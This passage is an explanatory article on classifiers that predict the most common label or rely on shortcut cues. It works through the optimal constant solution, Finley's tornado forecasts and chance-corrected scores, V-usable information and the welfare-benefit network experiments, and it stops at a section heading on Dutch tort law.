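# Classifiers that predict the most common answer instead of reading their inputs

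## What it means to predict the most common answer

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input might be a chest X-ray, with the labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or an email, with "spam" and "not spam". Engineers rarely write the rule that connects inputs to labels. They collect examples with known correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers fit those examples. This is called supervised learning. According to the textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Foundations*, its aim is to predict the labels of examples not used in training.

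A classifier can score well while making little use of its inputs. Suppose 95 of every 100 X-rays show no pneumonia. A program that always returns "no pneumonia" is right 95% of the time, and it would score the same if every X-ray were replaced with a blank image. Neural networks, the adjustable many-layered functions behind most modern classifiers, can come to behave in nearly the same way, either on all their inputs or within groups of inputs that are easy to recognise. The usual score often doesn't reveal this behaviour.

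That score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, engineers split their data in two, train the classifier on one part and test it on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the convention as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

Most classifiers return a probability for each label, and a threshold converts the probabilities into an answer. With two labels, the default is to answer "positive" when its probability exceeds 50%. Training changes the classifier in small steps that reduce a loss, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. Accuracy is a poor guide for these steps because most of them change no answers. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for each example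 is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 nats when that probability is 1, 0.693 nats when it is 0.5, and 4.6 nats when it is 0.01.

### The best answer that ignores the input

The label marginal is how often each label occurs in the data, regardless of the input. In the X-ray example, the two labels occur 5% and 95% of the time. A large difference like this is called a class imbalance. The majority predictor is the classifier that gives every input the most common label.

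Whether the majority label is the best constant answer depends on how error is measured. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "optimal constant solution" for the single output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data when it is used for every input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the result of a naive strategy of minimizing error while ignoring the input. For two labels, we can find it with a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of positive cases.

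If a share p of the cases is positive, always answering "positive" has accuracy p, and always answering "negative" has accuracy 1 − p. The most accurate constant answer is therefore the majority label.

Under squared error, the best constant prediction is instead p, the frequency of positive cases. If y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and the classifier always returns the same number c, the average of (c − y)² is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero when c = p.

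Cross-entropy gives the same result. If a fraction p of cases are positive and the classifier gives "positive" a probability q on every case, its average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. Kang and colleagues show that with more than two labels, the best constant prediction matches the frequency of each label. The raw scores inside the network may differ between solutions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

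Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes this as "honesty is the best policy". A forecaster who sees no input does best, on average, by reporting the label marginal, which is the overall probability of each label.

Even when a classifier uses its input, the best prediction depends on whether the scoring counts exact hits or measures distance from the target. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives an example in which the target equals x with probability 0.8 and −x with probability 0.2. Under squared loss, the best prediction is 0.8x − 0.2x = 0.6x, a value the target never takes unless x is zero. If only exact hits count, the best prediction is x, the more likely value.

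### One thousand cases

If 50 of 1,000 cases are positive, the majority predictor always answers "negative" and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. The table gives the average loss for several classifiers that each assign a single probability of being positive to every case.

| Probability of "positive", every case | Cross-entropy (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.2500 |
| 10% | 0.215 | 0.0500 |
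| 5% | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.240 | 0.0491 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.0500 |

All five classifiers have the same accuracy at the usual threshold, since none gives "positive" a probability above 50%. Their losses differ, and both losses are lowest at 5%. Under cross-entropy, the worst choice is to predict with complete certainty that every case is negative, because the 50 positive cases then have a probability of zero and an infinite loss. The majority predictor and the optimal constant solution therefore give the same answers here, although their outputs differ. The 5% classifier is even perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, since exactly 5% of the cases to which it gives 5% are positive. But it gives every case the same probability, so it can't identify which 50 are positive.

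When a network starts training with outputs near 50%, its loss is about 0.693. Moving every output to 5% lowers the loss to 0.199, a 71% reduction. The network can do this by adjusting only the output bias, a number the last layer adds to its score whatever the input. Setting the bias to ln(50/950), or about −2.94, is sufficient. The loss can therefore fall by more than two thirds without the network learning to recognise positive cases, although someone watching the loss might reasonably think it was learning to do so.

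Stronger imbalance makes the effect larger. TensorFlow's *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for a machine-learning library, uses 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. Predicting a 50% chance of fraud for every transaction gives a loss of 0.693. Setting the output bias to match the fraud rate before training lowers the expected loss to about 0.013. The tutorial recommends this because otherwise the network learns only that fraud is rare during its first passes through the data. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practitioner's guide, gives the same advice and describes the steep early drop in loss as a stage where the network is "basically just learning the bias".

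Accuracy is hardly more informative on such data. In the tutorial's main run, after one pass through the training data, the network caught 12 of the 82 frauds in the held-out data and had an accuracy of 99.84%. Answering "no fraud" every time would have given 99.82%. Google's machine-learning course warns against relying on accuracy in such cases for this reason, and a critic made the same complaint about a set of tornado forecasts in 1884.

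### What an answer can depend on

A classifier that always gives the same answer uses none of its input. Few trained networks do this. More often, a failing network uses some of the input but misses what matters. Both kinds of failure can occur in natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

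Instead of always giving the same answer, a slightly more complex classifier may rely on a cue, an easily detected feature that correlates with the label but does not determine it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) gives two examples from standard datasets, where negation words in the hypothesis correlate with "contradiction" and high word overlap between the premise and hypothesis correlates with "entailment". A classifier may also use all of one part of the input and ignore another, for instance by reading only the hypothesis. The task requires using the whole input, including how its parts relate. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", though every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. A classifier that measures overlap uses both sentences but will still get this pair wrong, because overlap does not show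 who thanked whom.

A cue divides the inputs into groups, and the earlier algebra applies within each group. A classifier that can detect only which group an input belongs to maximizes accuracy by predicting the most common label in that group. It minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the group prevalence, which is the frequency of the label among inputs that share the cue.

Suppose that the 1,000 cases are X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats serious cases and sent 60 images, 45 of them showing pneumonia. Hospital B sent 940, with 5 showing it. A classifier that detects only the hospital, and answers "pneumonia" for A and "no pneumonia" for B, gets 980 cases right. This raises accuracy from the overall majority predictor's 95% to 98%. If the classifier gives each hospital's prevalence as its probability, cross-entropy falls from 0.199 to about 0.065. But all 15 healthy patients at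 A get a false alarm, and all 5 sick patients at B go undetected, because the classifier predicts the most common answer within each hospital. Its clear improvement over the overall majority predictor makes this problem harder to catch, but an engineer would find it by checking worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of patients.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate was enough to make reasonably good predictions.

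### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but do not "transfer to more challenging testing conditions", such as use in the real world. In their account, only some of the rules that fit the training data also work on new data drawn in the same way, which is what an ordinary test set contains. Shortcuts are the rules in this smaller group that fail when the data differ in some systematic respect, while the rule that the designers intended still works.

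One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the training images: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images marks shape as the right choice, so that expectation comes from people.

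Whether the majority predictor is a shortcut depends on the class balance. With equal numbers of stars and moons, it is not a solution at all, because it fails on half of the training data. With a 95 to 5 split, it is a shortcut, because it passes an ordinary test that requires 90% accuracy but fails when the labels are balanced.

Some later papers define shortcuts more strictly. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, find that the 2020 description captures the essence but does not explain where shortcuts originate. They say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a correlation between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Relevance depends on the task, so the background of a bird photograph is irrelevant to naming the bird but highly relevant to naming its habitat. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based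 Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in later use. This definition is precise, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape fully determines the answer, so position adds no information and does not count as spurious. The field still has no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. The looser 2020 definition is more useful because it covers both the hospital case and the stars.

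### Weak evidence and ignored evidence

Sometimes the most common answer is the best one to give for every input. Suppose that a blood test is the only input for the 1,000 cases. Of the 100 people who test high, 30 have the disease, and of the other 900, 20 have it. Most people don't have the disease even among those who test high, so no rule based on this test can be more accurate than always answering "negative". A classifier that does this has not failed, because the evidence is too weak to support a more accurate rule.

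The Bayes predictor formalizes this distinction. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as the rule that returns, for each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss. No classifier can have a lower average loss. Meila (2022), in *Prediction Concepts*, stresses that this minimum depends on the problem, not on the model or learning method. It is zero when the input fully determines the label, as it probably does for telling written English from written Japanese. In the blood-test example, the lowest possible error rate is 5%, which the majority predictor already achieves.

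A classifier's probabilities contain more information than its answers. A classifier that made full use of the blood test would give 30% to the high group and about 2% to the rest, and its cross-entropy would be 0.157, against 0.199 for the best constant. Its answers at the 50% threshold would still match the majority predictor's on every case. Identical answers therefore don't prove that a classifier ignored its input. Proving that also requires showing that the input contained enough information for better answers. This is hard with medical images because nobody knows the lowest achievable error rate. It is much easier in an artificial task where the researchers wrote the rule themselves and a classifier that follows it makes no errors, which is why small networks on such tasks are so important in the argument over causes.

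### Four accounts of the cause

Researchers give four explanations for why a classifier may ignore evidence it has. The first concerns the training objective. Because the loss is an average, a rule that suits the common cases already achieves most of the possible reduction, and a classifier that follows it is doing what its designers asked. The second is that the cue and the intended rule agree on so many examples in the data that little or nothing separates them. The third concerns the dynamics of training. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks learn the label frequencies before they learn to tell inputs apart. Some may then make little further progress. The fourth is that the final layer fails to use the necessary information, even though the features computed before it (the representation) contain it.

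## Overall scores and input-removal tests

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions would be favourable to tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He published the results that July, and more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct. The replies to his paper introduced several of the scores that engineers now use to detect a majority predictor.

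In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pooled the 2,803 forecasts into one table that counts them by what the forecaster predicted and what then happened. Machine-learning engineers call this a confusion matrix.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

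Finley was right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley beat this majority predictor in only one of the four batches he reported, the eight-hour forecasts for May, where he got 550 of 558 right and it would have got 544.

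But Finley clearly had some skill. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and under 1% of his other forecasts. His accuracy is still lower than that of a forecaster with no skill, because almost all of the score comes from the 2,752 occasions without a tornado.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's corrections

Gilbert first left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by the number of times a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. He then allowed for luck. If the 100 warnings had nothing to do with the weather, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 of them would still have been followed by a tornado. Subtracting this number from the numerator and denominator gives (28 − 1.82)/(123 − 1.82) = 0.216.

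A forecaster that always gives the same answer scores 0, whichever answer it gives. Always saying "no tornado" produces no hits and no lucky hits, so the score is 0/51. Always saying "tornado" produces 51 hits, but all 51 are lucky hits, so the score is 0/2,752.

The logician C. S. Peirce published a different solution that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random, who predicted a tornado a fraction r of the time, had made the rest. The hit rate, the share of tornadoes that were forecast, is then i + (1 − i)r. The false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions that got a warning, is (1 − i)r. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate leaves i. For Finley's forecasts, i is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. An infallible forecaster making 52% of the forecasts and a guesser making the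 others, with warnings about 5% of the time, would be expected to produce Finley's table.

Peirce's score is also 0 for both constant forecasters, since the two rates are either both 0 or both 1. Finley's Peirce score is much higher than his Gilbert score because Peirce's formula divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet occasions, so they barely lower the result. In Gilbert's score, the false alarms make up more than half of the denominator.

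### Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation

Three scores in common use today are close relatives of these.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label. Finley was right on 54.9% of the tornadoes and 97.4% of the quiet occasions, so his balanced accuracy is 76.1%. With two labels, balanced accuracy equals (1 + Peirce's score)/2, which for Finley is (1 + 0.523)/2, and a constant forecaster always gets 50%.

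Cohen's kappa compares the accuracy A with E, the accuracy expected if the forecasts and the weather were unrelated but each kept its own frequencies. It equals (A − E)/(1 − E). For Finley, E is (100 × 51 + 2,703 × 2,752)/2,803² = 0.9474, and kappa is (0.9661 − 0.9474)/(1 − 0.9474) = 0.355. A constant forecaster's accuracy equals E, so its kappa is 0. Murphy recounts that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived this score for Finley's table in 1888 but objected to averaging forecasts of such different kinds at all. Doolittle thought that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

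The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between forecast and outcome when both are coded as 0 or 1. For Finley's forecasts it is (28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23)/√(100 × 2,703 × 51 × 2,752) = 0.377. It is also the geometric mean of two differences, Peirce's 0.523 and the difference between how often a tornado followed a warning and how often one followed an all-clear, 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271. To score well, a forecaster has to catch the tornadoes and issue reliable warnings. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when the forecaster does well in all four cells of the table. For a constant forecaster the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the software library scikit-learn reports as 0, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Performance metrics in machine learning*.

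All of these scores reveal a constant forecaster, but they rate other forecasters differently. The next table adds two invented forecasters for the same 2,803 occasions Finley faced. A cautious forecaster issues a single warning, which is correct. An anxious one issues 500 warnings and correctly predicts 45 of the 51 tornadoes.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Gilbert | Peirce | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Matthews |
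|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | undefined |
| Cautious | 98.2% | 0.019 | 0.020 | 51.0% | 0.038 | 0.139 |
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.216 | 0.523 | 76.1% | 0.355 | 0.377 |
| Anxious | 83.6% | 0.072 | 0.717 | 85.9% | 0.135 | 0.250 |

### What each score can miss

Balanced accuracy ranks the anxious forecaster first, although 455 of the 500 warnings are false. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research group, explains that Peirce's score approaches the plain hit rate when the event is rare, because correct negatives far outnumber false alarms. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early oesophageal cancer, warns that even balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness. When nearly every patient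 is healthy, even a small false-alarm rate produces a prohibitive number of false alarms.

Those false alarms do lower kappa and the Matthews correlation, but as a result both scores depend heavily on how common the positive label is. Baygin and colleagues took a classifier that is right on 80% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, and changed only the share of positives, from one half to one in a thousand. Its balanced accuracy stayed at 85%, but its kappa fell from 0.700 to 0.014 and its Matthews correlation from 0.704 to 0.074. So a kappa near zero may come from a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer, or from a fairly good one used where positives are very rare.

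The Matthews correlation is also inflated for forecasters who rarely depart from the majority answer. The cautious forecaster, who caught one tornado in 51, scores 0.139, seven times the Peirce score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) traces this to a factor that grows as the decisions become more one-sided. With two labels, the Matthews correlation equals the Peirce score times √(PN/P′N′), where P and N count the actual positives and negatives, and P′ and N′ count the forecast ones. A forecaster who rarely says "tornado" has a tiny P′, which makes the factor large.

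With three or more labels, kappa and the Matthews correlation can both rise when the classifier makes extra mistakes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an example. As another example, suppose there are 900 cases of A, 50 of B and 50 of C, and the classifier calls all of them A. If ten more cases of B are added and it wrongly calls them all C, kappa rises from 0 to 0.07 and the Matthews correlation rises from 0, by the usual convention, to 0.13. The classifier's answers now have some relation to the labels, although it still gets only the As right.

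Delgado and Tibau (2019) make a stronger complaint about kappa in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, describing tables in which kappa rises as a classifier gets worse. In tables with 1 hit, 1 correct negative and 5 false alarms, increasing the misses from 10 to 100 raises kappa from −0.62 to −0.10, while the Matthews correlation falls from −0.74 to −0.82. This is a real defect, but with two labels it matters less than their title suggests, because it affects only classifiers that already do worse than chance. As long as kappa is above zero, adding misses or false alarms can only lower it.

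Researchers still disagree about which score to prefer. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) defend the claim in their title, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that earlier studies often found the Matthews correlation more stable than accuracy under strong imbalance, though the drop from 0.704 to 0.074 shows that this stability is limited. In the experiments of *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the decision thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation shifted as the event became rarer, from one case in a hundred to one in a million. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites earlier surveys that advise researchers to consider the prevalence and the threshold when choosing a score.

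Balanced accuracy is the most convenient of these scores for catching a majority predictor, because with two labels such a classifier always scores 50%. It should appear with the four counts, from which readers can compute the other scores. *CARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reason over conflicting evidence, reports balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation together to separate meaningful performance from "one-sided prediction collapse". It also reports the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two labels, which is zero for any classifier that always gives the same answer.

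### Comparing the loss with the entropy of the labels

All the scores in the last table depend only on the classifier's answers. The blood-test classifier described earlier made full use of its input but answered "negative" every time, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its kappa is 0. Detecting that it used the input requires testing its probabilities.

One such test is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Any constant classifier scores 0.5, while the blood-test classifier scores 0.76.

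Another test compares the classifier's cross-entropy with the entropy of the labels. If label k has frequency p_k, the entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is the lowest loss a classifier can get by giving every input the same output. With 5% positives, it is 0.199 nats. If a classifier's loss on held-out data is clearly below the entropy, its outputs must follow the labels to some extent. The entropy should be computed from the held-out labels, since their frequencies may differ from those in the training data.

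A loss at or above the entropy is harder to interpret. If the X-ray classifier that detects only the hospital gave its answers with 99.999% confidence, each of its 20 errors would add 11.5 nats to the total loss, and its average loss would be 0.230. That is worse than the best constant, although the classifier uses its input. Such overconfidence is common after long training. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models for ten passes through a large inference dataset. By the end, the models' loss advantage over the label frequencies was at its lowest, but their test accuracy had declined only slightly.

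### Blanking, shuffling and measuring variation

A more direct test is to remove the input, for example by replacing every X-ray with a blank image, and compare the outputs with the original ones. If they are all the same, the classifier was ignoring the images. Different outputs are much harder to interpret, because a blank image is unlike anything in the training data and the outputs might have changed only because the picture is darker than usual.

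Shuffling avoids this problem by keeping the inputs realistic. The engineer replaces each patient's X-ray with that of another patient, chosen at random, leaves the labels in place and runs the classifier again. If the outputs stay the same for every patient, they do not depend on the images. If the outputs change but the score stays the same, the classifier responds to the images in a way unrelated to the labels.

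Shuffling makes the predictions independent of the labels while preserving how often each occurs, which is the baseline that kappa and Gilbert's score use to correct for chance. If we shuffled Finley's weather maps, about 7% of his forecasts would change, and we would expect 1.82 hits. Accuracy would fall only about two points, from 96.6% to 94.7%, because nearly all the forecasts are correct negatives both times. Balanced accuracy would fall from 76% to about 50%. When labels are imbalanced, balanced accuracy and the loss are therefore better measures for a shuffling test than plain accuracy.

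Engineers can also measure how much the outputs vary from one input to another, which requires no labels. A constant classifier has a variance of zero. If a calibrated two-label classifier gives a case the probability f, the expected squared error on that case is f(1 − f). Averaged over all cases, this is p(1 − p) minus the variance of f, where p is the overall share of positives. The first term is the squared error of the best constant, so the variance is how much the classifier improves on that constant. Without calibration this equality fails, and a network whose outputs vary widely may be responding to noise.

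### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned the comparison between predicting with and without the input into a general measure. The measure addresses a limitation of Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Encrypting a message does not change its mutual information with the label, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the encrypted message is nearly useless to any practical classifier.

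Their measure therefore depends on a family V of models, such as all the classifiers that training a certain network can produce. Each model f in the family takes either an input x or an empty input ∅ and returns a probability for every label. The family must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a model in the family can output a distribution, the family must also contain a model that outputs that distribution whatever the input, so the optimal constant solution has to be available. Neural networks can usually meet this condition by setting some weights to zero.

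Two quantities follow, each an average over the data:

- H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log f[∅](y) that any model in V can reach.
- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any model in V can reach.

V-usable information, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), measures how much the input helps models in the family V predict the label. A model with an empty input can learn only how often each label occurs, so H_V(Y) is normally the entropy of the labels. V-usable information is never negative, and it is zero if the inputs and labels are independent. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is more limited, processing the input can increase V-usable information, as decrypting a text does.

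To estimate V-usable information, Ethayarajh and colleagues train a model twice, once on the real inputs and once with each input replaced by an empty string, keeping the labels the same. They then compare the two losses on held-out examples from the same source. They also define a pointwise version for a single example, which is the log probability that the first model gives to the correct label minus the log probability that the second model gives to it. The average of these values is the V-usable information. A negative value means that the second model, which can learn only how common each label is, gave the correct label a higher probability. This can happen, for example, when the example is mislabeled.

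As a small example, suppose that the models in V can detect only which of the two hospitals each of the 1,000 X-rays came from. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

| Cases | Number | Probability of correct label, empty input | Probability of correct label, X-ray | Pointwise information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 45 | 5% | 75% | 3.91 |
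| Hospital A, healthy | 15 | 95% | 25% | −1.93 |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 5 | 5% | 0.5% | −3.23 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 935 | 95% | 99.5% | 0.07 |

The entropy of the labels is 0.286 bits, and the loss with the X-rays is 0.094 bits. The usable information is therefore 0.193 bits, which is also the average of the last column weighted by the number of cases.

This measure describes a dataset and a family of models. To examine one trained classifier, an engineer can subtract its held-out loss from the entropy of the labels. If the result is about zero, but another model of the same family extracts much more information from the same inputs, the classifier has left usable evidence unused. This comparison helps to distinguish ignored evidence from weak evidence. If no model in the family extracts much information, the inputs may still contain evidence that a better family could use.

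### Why a classifier that reads only a cue passes

In the example, a model that uses no information about the lungs has a loss of 0.065 nats, compared with a label entropy of 0.199, so it accounts for two thirds of the entropy. It also scores well on other measures, with a balanced accuracy of 94% and a kappa and Matthews correlation of 0.81. Shuffling the X-rays across all patients cuts its expected accuracy from 98% to about 90% and raises its expected loss to 0.33 nats. Its outputs also vary widely, from 0.5% to 75%. Because the cue is part of the input, removing the input makes the predictions worse, just as it would for a classifier that uses the lungs.

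In real datasets, a small part of the input can carry much of the information about the label. Ethayarajh and colleagues studied a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For BERT, an early pretrained language model, the posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. A classifier that checked only for those words would pass every test in this section but miss hate speech phrased without them. The researchers also trained BERT on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with the words in scrambled order. The average pointwise information for each of the three labels fell by less than 8%. A model can therefore do nearly as well on SNLI without the word order that distinguishes "The lawyer thanked the judge" from "The judge thanked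 the lawyer".

The tests become informative again when engineers run them on cases that share the cue. Within either hospital, the X-ray classifier gives every image the same output. Its balanced accuracy there is 50%, its loss equals the entropy of that hospital's labels, and swapping images between patients of the same hospital changes nothing. Conditional V-information, H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, X), applies the same idea by measuring how much the loss falls when a model that already has the cue C also receives the full input X. For text, *Data Checklist* (2024) estimates it by joining a written description of the cue to the original input, as part of a set of routine dataset checks.

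For a family of models that detects only the hospital, the conditional V-information is zero. For a family that could read the lungs perfectly, it would be 0.094 bits, which is the label entropy that remains once the hospital is known. But an engineer can't make any of these comparisons without knowing what C is. Someone who hasn't noticed the metal token in the corner of the X-rays and has no record of where each one was taken can't sort them by hospital.

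## Error rates on subgroups and rare cases

Choosing which groups to examine is easiest when a person wrote the rule that produced the labels, because an engineer can then build cases that test one part of the rule at a time. Bench-Capon (1993) did this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, using an invented welfare benefit to test whether neural networks could decide legal cases correctly and for the right reasons.

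### A benefit with six conditions

A pensioner could claim the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if all of these conditions held:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital is no more than £3,000.
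6. The hospital is within a set distance if the patient is staying there, or beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon's program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 values that mattered and 52 that did not. Half the claimants were eligible. The other 1,200 came in six batches of 200, one for each eligibility condition. Each claimant in a batch failed that batch's condition, and the program drew their remaining values at random, so most failed other conditions too.

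Three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of computation between input and output), scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% on 2,000 new cases. Bench-Capon then tested them on claimants who met every condition except possibly the one on age. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved these claimants at any age, even as young children. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age, but its threshold was far too low, and the gap between men and women was 15 years instead of five. None of the three networks responded to the distance to the hospital.

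A network can ignore two conditions and still score 99% because ineligible claimants rarely fail only one. Suppose it applies only the spouse condition. It rejects the 200 claimants designed to fail that condition and, on Bench-Capon's assumption, half of the other 1,000, who fail it by chance. That makes 700. In general, a network that applies k of the six conditions wrongly approves 1,200 × (1 − k/6)/2^k ineligible claimants. It also approves all 1,200 eligible ones, which gives these scores:

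| Conditions applied | Ineligible claimants rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 + 500 = 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 | 99.0% |

After four conditions are applied, 1,225 claimants still look eligible. Because 1,200 of them are, approving all 1,225 is right 98% of the time. Like the X-ray classifier that detected the hospital, the network gives the most common answer within a group, but it has to apply most of the correct rule to identify that group.

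Bench-Capon next ran the networks on test data in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. If half of the claimants in this data were eligible and the networks approved all of them, the networks also approved about half of the ineligible claimants. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks must have been weak on other conditions too.

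Training on single-failure cases largely fixed this. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on the single-failure test and 99% on the original one. Bench-Capon plotted the output of a retrained network against age and found the correct five-year gap between men and women, although both thresholds were 15 years too low. The retrained networks scored about the same on the original test as the first ones, which had ignored age, and Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

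Real claims might resemble either training set. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying, so those who don't qualify would tend to fail only one or two conditions. That would make real data more like the second set, provided that claimants understand the rules.

### The replication

Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software, reporting it briefly in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) and in full in a 2022 paper with the same main title. They built test sets in each of which only one part of the rule determines the label, so a classifier can do well only by learning that part. They compare these sets to unit tests in software, each of which checks a single component. The next table gives average accuracies over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer.

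| Training data | Original type of test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 original-type cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 original-type cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The best constant answer scores 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the others. Using about twenty times as many cases of the original type raised the distance score from 50% to only 64%. Switching to single-failure cases, without increasing the number of cases, raised it to 86%. The replication needed 50,000 single-failure cases to match the 98% that Bench-Capon reported with 2,400.

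The ranges of values in the replication explain why extra data of the original type helped so little. A claimant with random values has a 19% chance of meeting the contributions condition, 50% each for the spouse and absence conditions, and 30% for capital. Only 1.4% of such claimants meet all four. A rule that ignores age and distance would therefore score 99.8% on original-type cases, the same score as the networks trained on 50,000 of them. By the same calculation, only about one of the 2,400 training claimants failed on age alone, and about one on distance alone.

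The networks could represent both conditions. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance and removed the irrelevant values. The network with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 cases of the original type, then scored 99.7% on the age test and 97.8% on the distance test.

Other learning methods have also missed conditions in this task. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe a rule-learning program, HeRo, that reached high accuracy with rules that never mentioned contributions. Another program learned nearly perfect rules after an expert explained six of the cases it had got wrong.

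### Liability in Dutch tort law

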